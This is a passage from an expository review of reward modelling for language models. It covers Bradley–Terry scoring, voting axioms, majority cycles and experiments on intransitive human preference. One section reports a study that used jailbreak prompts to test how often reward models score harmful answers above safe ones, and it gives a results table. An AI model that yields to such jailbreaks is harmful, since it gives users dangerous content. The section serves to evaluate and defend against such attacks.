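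Fitted scores can go against a majority, as an example from Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, shows. Two of five raters rank three answers x, y, z, and the other three rank them z, x, y. Answer z is the Condorcet winner because it beats each of the others by three votes to two. But all five raters prefer x to y, which gives x a Borda score of 0.7, against 0.6 for z and 0.2 for y. The Bradley–Terry scores are 1.55 for x, 1.24 for z and 0 for y. The model therefore predicts that 58 per cent of raters will choose x over z, when 40 per cent do.

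If each comparison uses two answers drawn independently from the policy, the same proof shows that the fitted scores rank answers by a weighted Borda score, which is the chance of beating a fresh answer from that policy. In the five-rater example, x scores above z if the policy writes y, which no rater ranks first, more than a fifth of the time, and z scores above x if it writes y less often. As training makes poor answers rarer, new comparisons can therefore reverse the order of two good answers even if no rater's preferences change.

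Siththaranjan and colleagues treat disagreement as one case of hidden context, their term for anything that influences a judgment but is not an input to the reward model. The rater's identity is hidden context, and so are the date, the instructions the rater followed and the momentary fluctuations in Thurstone's model. Under mild conditions, the fitted scores rank answers by their average value to raters if the fluctuations are independent and have the same distribution for every answer, but disagreement between groups rarely has this form.

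Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose the information is worth 10 units to the poorer 20 per cent and minus 1 unit to everyone else. Its average value is 1.2 units, but 80 per cent of comparisons favour the answer without it, so a reward model learns to score that answer higher. No method could reliably recover the average from comparisons alone, because if one rater cared ten times as much about every answer, that rater's choices would stay the same while the average changed.

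A Borda score in effect replaces each rater's value for an answer with the share of other answers that the rater ranks below it. Strong feelings therefore count for less than they would in an average of the raters' values. Siththaranjan and colleagues think this is harmful in the grant example, but they also warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Borda voting also rewards tactical voting. If two of the three raters who favour z falsely report preferring y to x, the Borda score of x falls from 0.7 to 0.5 and z comes first. Raters who know how developers will use their judgments therefore have a reason to misreport them.

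### A distribution for each answer

As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model outputs a range of possible values for each answer. One version outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and trains on the loss

−log Φ( (μ(chosen) − μ(rejected)) / √(s(chosen)² + s(rejected)²) )

This model is Thurstone's Case III, which assumes uncorrelated values with unequal dispersions, and a neural network does the estimation. The other version outputs a probability for each of several evenly spaced values.

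r² is the variance of the means across answers, divided by the sum of that variance and the average variance within answers. It is near 1 when the answer explains most of the variation, and lower when hidden context matters more. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested it on Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons, in which some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The mean-and-deviation version gave 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined. The other version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. In both versions, the lower r² on the combined data revealed the mixture without labels for the two kinds of comparison. But the values differ so much between versions that a single r² means little on its own.

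The researchers then used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. In the table's cautious rows, each answer's score is the 1st percentile of its distribution.

| Reward model | Training data | Prefers harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
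| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and deviation | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and deviation, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Spaced values | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Spaced values, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement comes entirely from caution. Without it, both distributional models gave the harmful answer the higher score more often than the ordinary model did. Caution helps here because a helpful but harmful answer has a wide distribution of scores that extends to low values.

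The distributions also rest on assumptions that cannot be checked from comparisons. Choices do not show how strongly anyone feels, so the sizes of the values come from the assumed normal curve or spacing. Both versions also draw the values of two answers independently, although the same rater judges both. The mean-and-deviation version cannot represent a majority cycle, because the answer with the higher mean always wins more than half the time. The spaced-value version can represent mild cycles, like those in some sets of three dice where each die tends to beat the next, but none as strong as Condorcet's two-to-one cycle. Models that separate types of rater avoid the independence assumption.

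### Axioms for combining judgments

Social choice theory, the study of how groups can reach decisions from individual preferences, judges voting rules by axioms. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, apply four of them to reward modelling:

- Pareto optimality: if every comparison between two answers favours the same one, that answer ranks higher.
- Majority consistency: an answer that more than half the raters rank first comes first.
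- Pairwise majority consistency: if the majority choices form a ranking, the result is that ranking.
- Condorcet consistency: a Condorcet winner comes first.

With complete rankings and equally many comparisons for each pair, Bradley–Terry satisfies only the first. It fails the other three in the five-rater example. Three of the five raters rank z first, a majority prefers z to each rival, and the majority preferences form the ranking z, x, y, but the scores give x, z, y. Whether that is a fault depends on the purpose. Two raters put z last, while everyone puts x first or second, so x is a reasonable compromise.

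The problem is worse when the reward model is limited in what it can learn. As Xiao and colleagues report, Ge and colleagues (2024) studied rewards that are linear in their parameters, such as a weighted sum of fixed features. Changing one answer's score in such a model also changes others, and the model can violate even Pareto optimality. Ge and colleagues proposed a method that satisfies both Pareto optimality and majority consistency. It is based on the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many others they beat in majority votes.

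Xiao and colleagues argue that training on human feedback works well, even though it can break these axioms, because developers usually pay for only one judgment per pair. Each recorded choice probability is then 0 or 1, so an answer's Borda score is the share of rivals it beat, and an answer that beat them all must come first. They prove that Bradley–Terry satisfies pairwise majority and Condorcet consistency when every pair has exactly one judgment. They call this "largely incidental", since developers collect single judgments to save money.

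The theorem is about the recorded labels, which may not reflect what most raters think. Suppose that, for each pair, we independently pick one of the five raters at random and record that rater's preference. In the recorded labels, z is then the Condorcet winner 36 per cent of the time and x 40 per cent of the time, and the other 24 per cent of the time there is a cycle. Bradley–Terry finds the recorded winner, which is more often x than z, the group's true Condorcet winner. A network that gives similar scores to similar answers also pools labels across many prompts, which should again give something like the Borda score. The theorem is therefore a weak explanation of the method's success.

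When several raters judge each pair, Xiao and colleagues recommend replacing their votes with a single label for the majority's choice before fitting. If every rater has a complete ranking, the scores then follow the Copeland rule and satisfy all four axioms. In the five-rater example, z has two wins, x one and y none. However, a vote of 51 to 49 now counts the same as a unanimous one. If the majorities form a ranking, the gaps between scores also grow without limit, as they do when raters are unanimous. In Condorcet's cycle, each answer has one win, so the scores are equal again.

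### How likely majority cycles are

Liu, Long and colleagues argue that cycles are almost inevitable. They begin by assuming that each rater is equally likely to have any ranking, which voting theory calls the impartial culture. With three raters and three answers, the chance of a cycle is then 1 in 18. With n answers and any fixed number of raters above two, they prove that the chance is at least 1 − c₁ · exp(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. With three raters, the chance rises in this way because separate groups of three answers each have an independent 1 in 18 chance of a cycle. Thirty answers contain ten such groups, so the chance of a cycle is at least 43 per cent. With 300 answers, it is more than 99 per cent.

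The impartial culture is an extreme assumption, since it has the whole population evenly split on every pair. Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman, in *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles*, showed that for three options and a very large electorate, it makes a majority cycle most likely, unless the population's own majorities already form a cycle. *An Implication of the k-option Condorcet jury mechanism* (2001), an appendix to a paper by List and Goodin, found that with even slight systematic departures from the impartial culture, the chance of a cycle among three options goes to zero in the more typical case, and to one in the less typical case, as the number of voters grows.

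Liu, Long and colleagues therefore extend their theorem to answers of unequal strength. Each rater builds a ranking by picking a first choice with probability proportional to the answers' strengths, then a second choice from the rest, and so on. If the strengths stay between two fixed limits, the chance of a cycle still approaches one as the number of answers grows.

But under this rule the choices of the whole population follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so the population has no cycle and a scalar reward describes its preferences perfectly. The cycles arise because a small panel of raters is a poor sample. For the three answers about the blue sky, with scores of 1, 0 and −0.5, three raters drawn under this rule produce a majority cycle 2 per cent of the time, and 101 raters do so less than once in a million. The theorem holds the number of raters fixed while the number of answers grows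 without limit. It gives developers who want to match the views of a large population a reason not to trust the majorities of a small panel, but it does not show that a scalar reward fails to describe the population's preferences.

The theorem also leaves out the more troubling possibility of a population divided into blocs like Condorcet's, where more raters would only confirm the cycle. Evidence from politics suggests that such populations are uncommon but exist. In *On the (Sample) Condorcet Efficiency of Majority Rule*, Regenwetter, Adams and Grofman studied how often the majority in a sample matches the majority in the population. Their samples, drawn from national election surveys in Germany, France and the United States, rarely contained cycles. Kurrild-Klitgaard (2001), in *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting*, found one in a poll that asked Danish voters to compare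 possible prime ministers in pairs. Van Deemen (2014), in *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet's paradox*, judged the practical importance of the paradox "still unsettled". These findings apply only loosely to language models, because elections have few candidates while a model can write a vast number of answers to one prompt.

Liu, Long and colleagues acknowledge that raters usually rank only a few answers and that training stops before the policy settles on one of them. They prefer a Nash policy, which needs no scalar reward.

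### When only the order matters

In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) respond to doubts about Bradley–Terry by arguing that a reward model need not predict choice probabilities. In best-of-n sampling, a common use of reward models, the policy writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. Scores of 1, 0 and −0.5 therefore select the same answer as scores of 100, 3 and 2.

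If only the order matters, simpler training methods might be enough. Sun and colleagues labelled the answers in each comparison as winner and loser, trained an ordinary classifier to tell winners from losers one answer at a time, and used its log-odds as the score. They compared this method with Bradley–Terry in more than 12,000 runs, covering six language models, two datasets on helpfulness and harmlessness, three ways of sampling answers, six levels of labelling error, four quantities of labels, three kinds of reward model and five random seeds. An existing reward model provided the preference labels. Each new reward model was then used to pick the best of 500 answers, and was graded on the improvement as measured by the existing model.

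The classifiers generally did better than the Bradley–Terry model, and this remained true from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons. Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10 per cent of the labels were wrong, but its results worsened more as errors increased. Comparing answers to different prompts also improved the results, especially when the answers to a single prompt were of similar quality. The simulated rater could make these comparisons because it had a score for every answer to every prompt, but human raters might find it hard to compare a poem with tax advice.

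The simulated rater chose according to the Bradley–Terry model, with an error rate set by a reliability β. The experiments therefore show that Sun and colleagues' classifiers can recover a common scale from noisy labels, but they can't show what happens when raters disagree. The order-only argument doesn't solve this problem. A classifier that predicts whether an answer will win, without seeing its rival, estimates the answer's average chance of winning, which is its Borda score. In the five-rater example it would put x above z, as Bradley–Terry does. Best-of-n needs only the right order, but raters may disagree about what that order is, and in Condorcet's cycle the majority preferences don't form an order.

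Several other uses of a reward, including training with a KL penalty, depend on the differences between scores as well as their order. In the blue-sky example with τ at 1, replacing the scores with 3, 0 and −0.1, which have the same order, would give answer B a probability of 84 per cent instead of 44. Direct preference optimisation also depends on these differences, because it is designed to produce the same policy. In the five-rater example, a policy that starts with equal probabilities gives x 77 per cent of the time and z 23 per cent after training with τ at 0.25, although most raters prefer z to x.

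Gap sizes also matter when one policy has to serve many prompts, since training may accept a worse answer to one prompt for a better answer to another. They matter when developers add a helpfulness score to a safety score, because stretching either scale can change which answer has the highest total. A rule that withholds answers below a certain score also needs a meaningful zero, which comparisons do not provide. A developer may want a policy that reflects how raters split, giving one answer 60 per cent of the time if 60 per cent of raters prefer it to the other. Xiao and colleagues prove that a policy can match every pairwise split only when the choice probabilities follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

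## Laboratory experiments on intransitive preference

A group's majority preferences can form a cycle even when every rater ranks the options consistently. If individual raters also had cyclic preferences, fitting a separate reward to each person would not solve the problem. Experiments in the 1950s and early 1960s, including one by Davidson and Marschak, found no significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Tversky tried to design options that would produce one.

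### A decision rule that leads to cycles

Suppose an employer compares three job applicants on intelligence and experience. The unit ε is the largest difference in intelligence scores that the employer is willing to ignore.

| Applicant | Intelligence | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| x | 2ε | 6ε |
| y | 3ε | 4ε |
| z | 4ε | 2ε |

The employer cares most about intelligence but knows the scores are not perfectly reliable. If two applicants differ in intelligence by more than ε, the employer picks the more intelligent one. Otherwise the employer picks the more experienced one. Applicants x and y differ in intelligence by only ε, so x wins on experience, and y beats z for the same reason. But x and z differ by 2ε, so z beats x on intelligence.

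Tversky called this rule a lexicographic semiorder. It is lexicographic because the employer looks at experience only when intelligence does not decide the choice, as someone alphabetising words looks at the second letter only when the first letters match. It is a semiorder because small differences count as ties. The employer never gives an applicant an overall value, and two differences that are each too small to matter can add up to one that does.

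### Gambles and college applicants

Tversky's main experiment used five gambles, a to e. Gamble a paid $5.00 with a probability of 7/24. Each later gamble paid 25 cents less and had a 1/24 higher probability of winning, so e paid $4.00 with a probability of 11/24. The average winnings rose from $1.46 for a to $1.83 for e. Cards showed the payoff as a number but the probability as the black part of a disc, which made small differences in probability hard to see. Tversky expected some people to choose the gamble with the higher payoff when comparing neighbouring gambles, but the one with the higher probability when comparing a and e.

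In a screening session, 18 Harvard students judged the four neighbouring pairs and the pair a and e, three times each. As expected, eight preferred the higher payoff in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs but preferred e to a. These eight returned for five weekly sessions and judged all ten pairs 20 times each, with other gambles mixed in so that they would not remember their earlier choices. After each session they played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

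The first student chose a over b 75 per cent of the time, b over c 85 per cent, c over d 80 per cent and d over e 85 per cent. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the student should then have chosen a over e 99.7 per cent of the time, but did so 15 per cent of the time. Six of the eight students violated weak stochastic transitivity to some degree, always in the direction Tversky had predicted, and a statistical test rejected weak stochastic transitivity for five of them. One student described almost exactly the rule Tversky had in mind but, when asked whether it might lead to intransitive choices, replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

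The number of students who showed the expected pattern depended on the spacing of the gambles. Tversky gave 36 other students the screening test with three sets of gambles. Thirteen showed the pattern with the original set, six when the steps in probability were twice as large, and eight when the steps in payoff were smaller.

In a second experiment, 36 students chose between hypothetical college applicants. Each applicant had percentile ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill, and applicants with more ability always had less of the other two qualities. Fifteen students mostly ignored small differences in ability but chose the applicant with more ability when the difference was large. Tversky estimated how large a difference each of them would ignore, sorted them into four groups by that estimate, and designed five new applicants for each group.

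About two weeks later, these students judged each new pair three times. They picked the less able of two neighbouring applicants 78 per cent of the time, but the less able of the two most different applicants in only 2 of 45 choices. Their majority choices formed a cycle in 30.7 per cent of all sets of three applicants. The lexicographic semiorder predicted 30.2 per cent, and the best-fitting transitive model predicted 19.9 per cent. But Tversky had told the students that ability would naturally matter most and that the scores might not be reliable. Those are the two premises of the lexicographic semiorder, so the instructions may have led the students to use it more.

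Tversky was asking whether reliable intransitivity can be produced at all. Screening is legitimate for that purpose, since the test is whether a student's later choices violate transitivity. But even if all five rejections of transitivity are correct, they came from 18 students and a set of gambles designed to produce intransitive choices, so they don't show how common intransitivity is.

### Why counting cycles misleads

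Many later studies simply counted cycles. In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober explained why the count is a poor measure. Suppose someone prefers the larger of any two whole numbers from 0 to 101, with one exception. If they prefer 0 to 2, there is one cycle (2 over 1, 1 over 0, and 0 over 2). If they instead prefer 0 to 101, there are 100 cycles, one through each number in between. In both cases, changing a single judgment would make the preferences transitive.

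Noise also produces cycles. The three pairwise choices among three options have eight possible patterns, two of which are cycles, so someone who tosses a coin for each choice produces a cycle a quarter of the time, even though choice probabilities of 50 per cent satisfy every transitivity condition. In their own experiment, Regenwetter and colleagues found a participant with 55 cycles in 200 sets of three choices whose data fitted a transitive model well, and another with only 29 whose data did not. The strength of the evidence against transitivity depends on how far the choice proportions lie outside the range consistent with it, given how many choices each proportion is based on.

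Tversky's statistical test did take this into account, but it used the wrong reference distribution. The test compared the probability of the data under a transitive model with their probability under no restriction. Tversky set each choice proportion that conflicted with the transitive model to one half, then used a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom for each proportion he had changed.

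The ordinary chi-square distribution is correct, in large samples, when a hypothesis fixes parameters at exact values. Transitivity only requires them to lie on the right side of a boundary. For example, if the hypothesis is that a coin lands heads at least half the time, and the coin is fair, about half of all samples fit the hypothesis perfectly and give a test statistic of zero. An ordinary chi-square distribution does not allow for this. The correct distribution is a weighted mixture of chi-square distributions, with weights that depend on the shape of the permitted region near the best fit.

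Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) point out another flaw in Tversky's analysis in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*: it did not allow each student to have a different true ranking. For the first student, Tversky's statistic of 11.8 measures the distance from the ranking a, b, c, d, e. The ranking b, c, d, e, a fits that student's choices better, with a statistic of 9.3.

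Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne corrected the test in 1985 and found that only one of Tversky's violations was statistically significant. Few researchers noticed the reanalysis; Regenwetter and colleagues counted fewer than 25 citations of it over 20 years, compared with more than 600 of Tversky's paper. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues argued in *Violations of transitive preference* (2024) that the reanalysis was too conservative. Using a more accurate method developed since then, they rejected weak stochastic transitivity for three of the eight students.

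### A person whose ranking changes

A person can clearly violate weak stochastic transitivity without ever holding a cyclic preference. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine a professor who teaches in a different building on each of Monday, Wednesday and Friday, and always meets a student at whichever of two places is closer to that day's classroom. From nearest to farthest, the three possible meeting places are a, b, c on Monday; b, c, a on Wednesday; and c, a, b on Friday. The professor therefore chooses a over b, b over c, and c over a two-thirds of the time each, as in Condorcet's paradox.

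In the mixture model of preference, every choice comes from a transitive ranking, but the ranking can change between choices. The probability of choosing a over b is the total probability of the rankings that place a above b. The model can be tested even though it doesn't restrict how often each ranking occurs.

In any one ranking, at most two of the statements "a is above b", "b is above c" and "c is above a" can be true. Averaging over rankings therefore gives

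P(a over b) + P(b over c) + P(c over a) ≤ 2

Since P(c over a) = 1 − P(a over c), this is equivalent to the triangle inequality:

P(a over b) + P(b over c) − P(a over c) ≤ 1

Suppose each choice follows a ranking drawn at random from a mixture of rankings. If a beats b 90 per cent of the time and b beats c 90 per cent of the time, a must beat c at least 80 per cent of the time. This is because c can rank above a only if b ranks above a or c ranks above b. Each of these has a probability of 10 per cent, so the probability that c ranks above a is at most their sum, 20 per cent. For up to five options, if every set of three satisfies this inequality, some mixture of rankings reproduces all the choice probabilities. With more options, further conditions apply.

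Neither the triangle inequality nor weak stochastic transitivity implies the other. The professor's choices satisfy the triangle inequality but violate weak transitivity. Someone who chooses a over b and b over c 90 per cent of the time, but a over c only 70 per cent of the time, satisfies weak transitivity but violates the triangle inequality. For three options, weak transitivity permits three-quarters of all possible combinations of choice probabilities, and the triangle inequality permits two-thirds.

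A person whose choices follow the mixture model can be rational, but that doesn't justify representing their preferences with a scalar reward. The professor's preferences are sensible every day, but a Bradley–Terry model fits them as badly as it fits the preferences of Condorcet's three groups.

### Testing the mixture model

Regenwetter and colleagues tested the triangle inequality on 107 sets of group data from earlier studies. The choice proportions violated it in 12 sets, but only four violations were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, about as many as chance would produce. These data combine the choices of many people, so a minority with cyclic preferences could easily go unnoticed.

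Data from individuals are more informative. Six of Tversky's eight students violated the triangle inequality, but Regenwetter and colleagues found only one of the violations statistically significant. That student chose a over d 60 per cent of the time and d over e every time. Under any mixture of rankings, the student would then choose a over e at least 60 per cent of the time, but did so only 25 per cent of the time.

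They also repeated the experiment with 18 students at the University of Illinois, without screening them. The students judged three sets of five gambles, with 20 choices for each pair. One set was Tversky's with payoffs adjusted for inflation, another had equal average winnings for all five gambles, and the third offered prizes such as film rentals and sandwiches. With Tversky's gambles, 14 of the 18 students satisfied every triangle inequality exactly. Across all three sets, one student produced two significant violations and the others produced none. With 54 tests at the 5 per cent level, chance alone would produce two or three.

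A test with little statistical power would also find few violations. To estimate the power, Regenwetter and colleagues simulated 1,000 sets of choice probabilities that violate the model, drawn evenly from everything outside the permitted region. The test detected 76.6 per cent of them. This average is only limited reassurance, because many of the simulated violations do not closely resemble the choices of people following a rule like Tversky's. Tversky's first student, who chose a over e 15 per cent of the time, violated six triangle inequalities, but the test did not reject the mixture model for that student (p = 0.34).

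A significant violation would not prove that a preference is cyclic either. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2023) gives the example of someone who always prefers x to y, y to z and x to z, but sometimes chooses by mistake. If the error rate is 5 per cent for each of the first two pairs and 25 per cent for x and z, the person chooses x over z 75 per cent of the time, but the triangle inequality requires at least 90 per cent. This could happen if x and z are unusually hard to compare.

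In 2005, Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson reached the opposite conclusion from the same data. They used Bayesian methods to compare several models of Tversky's data and found that his account did best. Regenwetter and colleagues object that the comparison left out mixture models, so it could not show that the students' preferences were cyclic rather than changeable.

### Are repeated choices independent?

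Regenwetter and colleagues' test treats a person's repeated choices as independent draws from a distribution that stays the same throughout the experiment. Birnbaum and Bahra (2012) found in *Testing transitivity of preferences using linked designs* that most of their participants violated this assumption, and they argue that choice proportions alone can therefore mislead.

If the professor keeps one ranking for a whole day, no day's choices contain a cycle. Drawing a new ranking before every choice would give the same proportions, but a third of all sets of three choices would form a cycle. Cyclic preferences can also go undetected in the proportions. For example, someone who follows the cycle a over b, b over c, c over a in half the sessions, and the ranking c, b, a in the other half, satisfies the triangle inequality exactly.

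Birnbaum and Gutierrez ask people to make each choice twice and look at whole patterns of choices. They assume that each person has a true pattern, which may or may not be transitive, and that each pair has its own error rate. If 32 per cent of people change their choice on a pair the second time, its error rate e satisfies 2e(1 − e) = 0.32, so e is 20 per cent. A true cycle should recur when the choices are repeated, which a cycle caused by error is unlikely to do. Birnbaum and Gutierrez gave Tversky's gambles to hundreds of people, and very few repeated a cyclic pattern. Slightly more did so when charts showed the probabilities without numbers, as Tversky's discs had.

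Birnbaum and Bahra tested the lexicographic semiorder more directly. Their gambles differed in the probability of winning, the higher prize and the lower prize, and each of three sets varied two of these and fixed the third. Someone who ignores differences of less than $10 in the lower prize should do so in every set, so cycles in one set predict cycles in another. Only one of 136 people showed cycles in two sets that a single such rule could explain, and that person's other choices contradicted the rule. Regenwetter's group and Birnbaum disagree about method, but both find little evidence that cyclic preferences are common.

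### Lotteries built to produce cycles

Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, argue that earlier experiments found few cycles because they used the wrong lotteries. They started from a mathematical paradox. Investment A pays $4 million with probability 2/3 and otherwise $1 million, B always pays $3 million, and C pays $5 million with probability 1/3 and otherwise $2 million. If the returns are independent, A earns more than B with probability 2/3, B earns more than C with probability 2/3, and C earns more than A with probability 5/9. Someone paid for picking the better performer in each pair should therefore choose in a cycle.

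Using this paradox as a guide, Butler and Pogrebna designed ten sets of three lotteries, plus a control set. One hundred students at the University of Warwick judged every pair twice. Cycles were the most common pattern in three of the ten sets. On average, 26.5 per cent of the patterns were cycles, barely more than coin tosses would produce, so the evidence for intransitive preference comes from how often people repeated their cycles.

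The clearest case involved three lotteries, each with three equally likely outcomes. X paid £15, £15 or £3, Y always paid £10, and Z paid £27, £5 or £5. In each of two rounds, about 60 per cent of the 100 students chose in a cycle. Thirty-one students gave the same pattern of choices both times, and for 26 of them that pattern was a cycle. If all 100 had chosen at random, only about three would have repeated the same cycle. In the control set, about 6 per cent of patterns were cycles and only one student repeated one.

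The paradox was useful for finding these lotteries, but it does not explain the students' choices. Most preferred Y to X, Z to Y, and X to Z. Someone who wanted the lottery more likely to win would have the opposite preference in each pair.

Butler and Pogrebna also asked the students to rank all three lotteries. If each choice follows a ranking drawn from a fixed mixture, Y cannot come first more often than it beats Z, because every ranking with Y first also places Y above Z. Yet Y came first 48.5 per cent of the time and beat Z in only 35.5 per cent of choices between the two. This result rules out a simple mixture of rankings, but it does not rule out that offering X changed how students compared Y with Z. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues report another reply, from Birnbaum, that people who make errors and whose rankings change but remain transitive could produce the same patterns.

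### Using response times

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues tried to settle the matter using decision times, so that their test would not depend on a particular model of error. People usually decide faster when they have a stronger preference. In the model, a person's leaning towards x over y on each occasion is a stable preference plus noise that averages zero. The direction of the leaning determines the choice, and a stronger leaning makes the choice faster.

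Suppose that, among the choices made within any given time, the person chose x at least as often as y. Then leanings at or above any given strength also favour x at least as often as y, so the average leaning cannot favour y. This holds for any distribution of the noise, so an unusual noise distribution cannot explain a cycle of strict preferences found in this way.

The professor's choices illustrate how the method handles changing rankings. Suppose the nearest place is worth 3 units, the next 2 and the farthest 1. The professor chooses a over b by one unit on two of the three days and b over a by two units on the other day, so the average difference is zero. Because the choices of b are the fastest, a does not lead from the beginning, and the method correctly finds no preference for a.

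Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to two existing experiments, in which 60 and 30 people made repeated choices between lotteries. For the average person, the method could determine all the preferences in 21 per cent of the possible loops of options in one experiment and 54 per cent in the other. Of those loops, 19 and 14 per cent respectively were cycles. The argument assumes that a given strength of preference always produces the same speed and that the true distributions of response times are known. In practice, there were at most a few dozen choices per pair, so some of these cycles may still be due to chance.

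### Comparing models of the same choices

Ranyard and colleagues reanalysed Tversky's data and four replications to find which model best described each person. One model was a version of the lexicographic semiorder with random error. In another, derived from Tversky's additive difference model, a person weighs the advantage in payoff against the advantage in probability, and the balance between them shifts steadily as the gambles get further apart. Both models can produce cycles. The table shows how conclusions about Tversky's eight students have changed with the method of analysis. In 2014, Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober used Bayes factors, which compare how well each model predicted the data before its parameters were fitted.

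| Analysis | Students violating weak stochastic transitivity | Students violating the triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky, chi-square test | 5 | not tested |
| Iverson and Falmagne, corrected test | 1 | not tested |
| Regenwetter and colleagues, corrected test | not tested | 1 |
| Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober, Bayes factors | 6 | 3 |
| Ranyard and colleagues, newer corrected test | 3 | 2 |

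The five experiments involved 116 people, but data were unavailable for 26 whom the original researchers had screened out. For 41 people, or 35 per cent of all 116, the model with the most Bayesian support violates weak stochastic transitivity. Four of them were among the 18 students in Regenwetter and colleagues' replication, whose choices also fitted the mixture model.

The more convincing evidence is that the violations were predictable. Ranyard and colleagues used separate choices by the same people to predict who would violate weak transitivity. In their likelihood-ratio tests, a model with such violations fit best for 19 of the 29 people they expected to violate it, but for only 4 of the 31 others with data. Random errors in one set of choices would not predict violations in another in this way. The lexicographic semiorder was clearly the better of the two intransitive models for only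 two people, compared with 23 for the weighing model. Most people with cyclic choices seem to have weighed all the information instead of ignoring small differences.

The Bayesian comparison favours models that make narrow predictions. The mixture model allows any choice probabilities within certain limits and spreads its predictions across all of them. The weighing model has two parameters and was designed for these gambles. For 15 of the 41 people, the best-fitting version also satisfied the triangle inequality, so changing rankings could explain their choices.

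### From gambles to answers

Much of this dispute is about whether anyone holds a cyclic preference at a single moment. A developer fitting a reward model faces the simpler question of whether one set of scores can reproduce a person's choices over time. For some people choosing between Tversky's gambles, no single set of scores can, whether their preferences are cyclic or merely changeable. These people are a minority in most of the experiments and can be hard to distinguish from people who are nearly indifferent and choose almost at random.

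Choices between the gambles formed cycles when the options were arranged in a chain, with one quality improving slightly at each step while another declined. Judgments of text might form cycles under similar conditions. Answers sampled from one language model could form such a chain, each a little easier to follow and a little less exact than the last. A rater might prefer the easier answer at every step but then choose the most exact answer over the easiest one. If developers compared each new version of a policy only with the previous version, each could beat the one before it and the last could still lose to the first.

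Tversky expected people to compare options one quality at a time when the qualities are presented one after another, and to judge each option as a whole when they see the options separately. Instructions that ask raters to consider accuracy, clarity and tone in turn could therefore make cycles more likely, though none of these experiments tested that.

These experiments also cannot show how often raters' preferences between AI answers are cyclic. Researchers chose the lotteries, and sometimes the participants, to make cycles likely, and the rate of cycles in Butler and Pogrebna's experiment ranged from about 60 per cent for one set of lotteries to 6 per cent for another. Answers also differ from simple gambles, which have two known qualities that an experimenter can vary in equal steps. An answer has many qualities, raters may disagree about what they are, and a factual error may decide the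 choice regardless of the answer's other merits. The experiment with college applicants is closer to judging text, but participants saw only three scores on a chart for each applicant.

The experiments are also not easy to repeat with text. Students could judge the same two gambles 20 times because the gambles looked alike and were separated by other gambles. A rater who sees the same two essays again will probably remember the earlier decision, so repeated choices would measure memory as well as preference.

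## Laboratory experiments on context and question format

Most experimenters who looked for cycles showed people two options at a time. Others kept two options fixed and changed the context, such as a third option, the form of the question or the order of presentation. A scalar reward implies that none of these changes matters, since an answer has the same score wherever it appears.

### Duplicate options

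In 1960 Gérard Debreu reviewed Luce's book and objected to the choice axiom, which requires independence of irrelevant alternatives. In Debreu's example, a customer picks a recording of a Debussy quartet half the time and one of a Beethoven symphony half the time. The shop then adds a second recording of the symphony with a different conductor, and the customer likes both versions equally. Under the axiom, the odds between any two records are even, so the customer should now pick each record a third of the time. But a customer who first decides between Debussy and Beethoven will still pick the quartet half the time, and each recording of the symphony a quarter of the time.

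Answers sampled from one language model are often near-duplicates of this kind. Suppose raters split evenly between the one-sentence answer about the blue sky and the comparison with bouncing balls, and we then add a copy of the one-sentence answer with one word changed. Under Luce's axiom, the bouncing-balls answer should fall from a half of the choices to a third. Intuitively it should stay near a half, because the raters who liked it have no new reason to change their minds. Yellott's condition about cups of coffee does not cover this case, because it requires every drink to be copied equally often, and here, as in Debreu's example, only one option is copied.

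The similarity effect is the general pattern that a new option takes more than its proportional share from the options it resembles. Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak tested Debreu's idea in 1963 by having people choose among gambles. *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982) reports that the odds between two gambles did change in their experiment. Tversky found in 1972 that the odds stayed constant when people judged which square contained more dots, but not when they chose among gambles or college applicants.

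A mixture of rankings can account for the similarity effect. If half the raters put both versions of the single sentence first and half put the bouncing balls first, the shares are 25, 25 and 50 per cent. But every mixture of rankings satisfies a weaker condition called regularity, under which adding an option never makes people more likely to choose an existing one. This is because anyone who ranks x first in the larger set also ranks it first in the smaller one. Becker and his colleagues found no violation of regularity, and in 1977 Luce still considered it the only general property of choice probabilities that no experiment had contradicted.

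### Elimination by aspects

Tversky's 1972 model, elimination by aspects, explains the similarity effect by describing how a person narrows down a set of options. An aspect is a feature that an option either has or lacks, and each aspect has a weight. The person proceeds as follows:

1. Ignore any aspect that all the remaining options share.
2. Pick one of the other aspects at random, with a probability proportional to its weight.
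3. Eliminate every option that lacks it.
4. Repeat until one option is left, choosing at random if nothing distinguishes the survivors.

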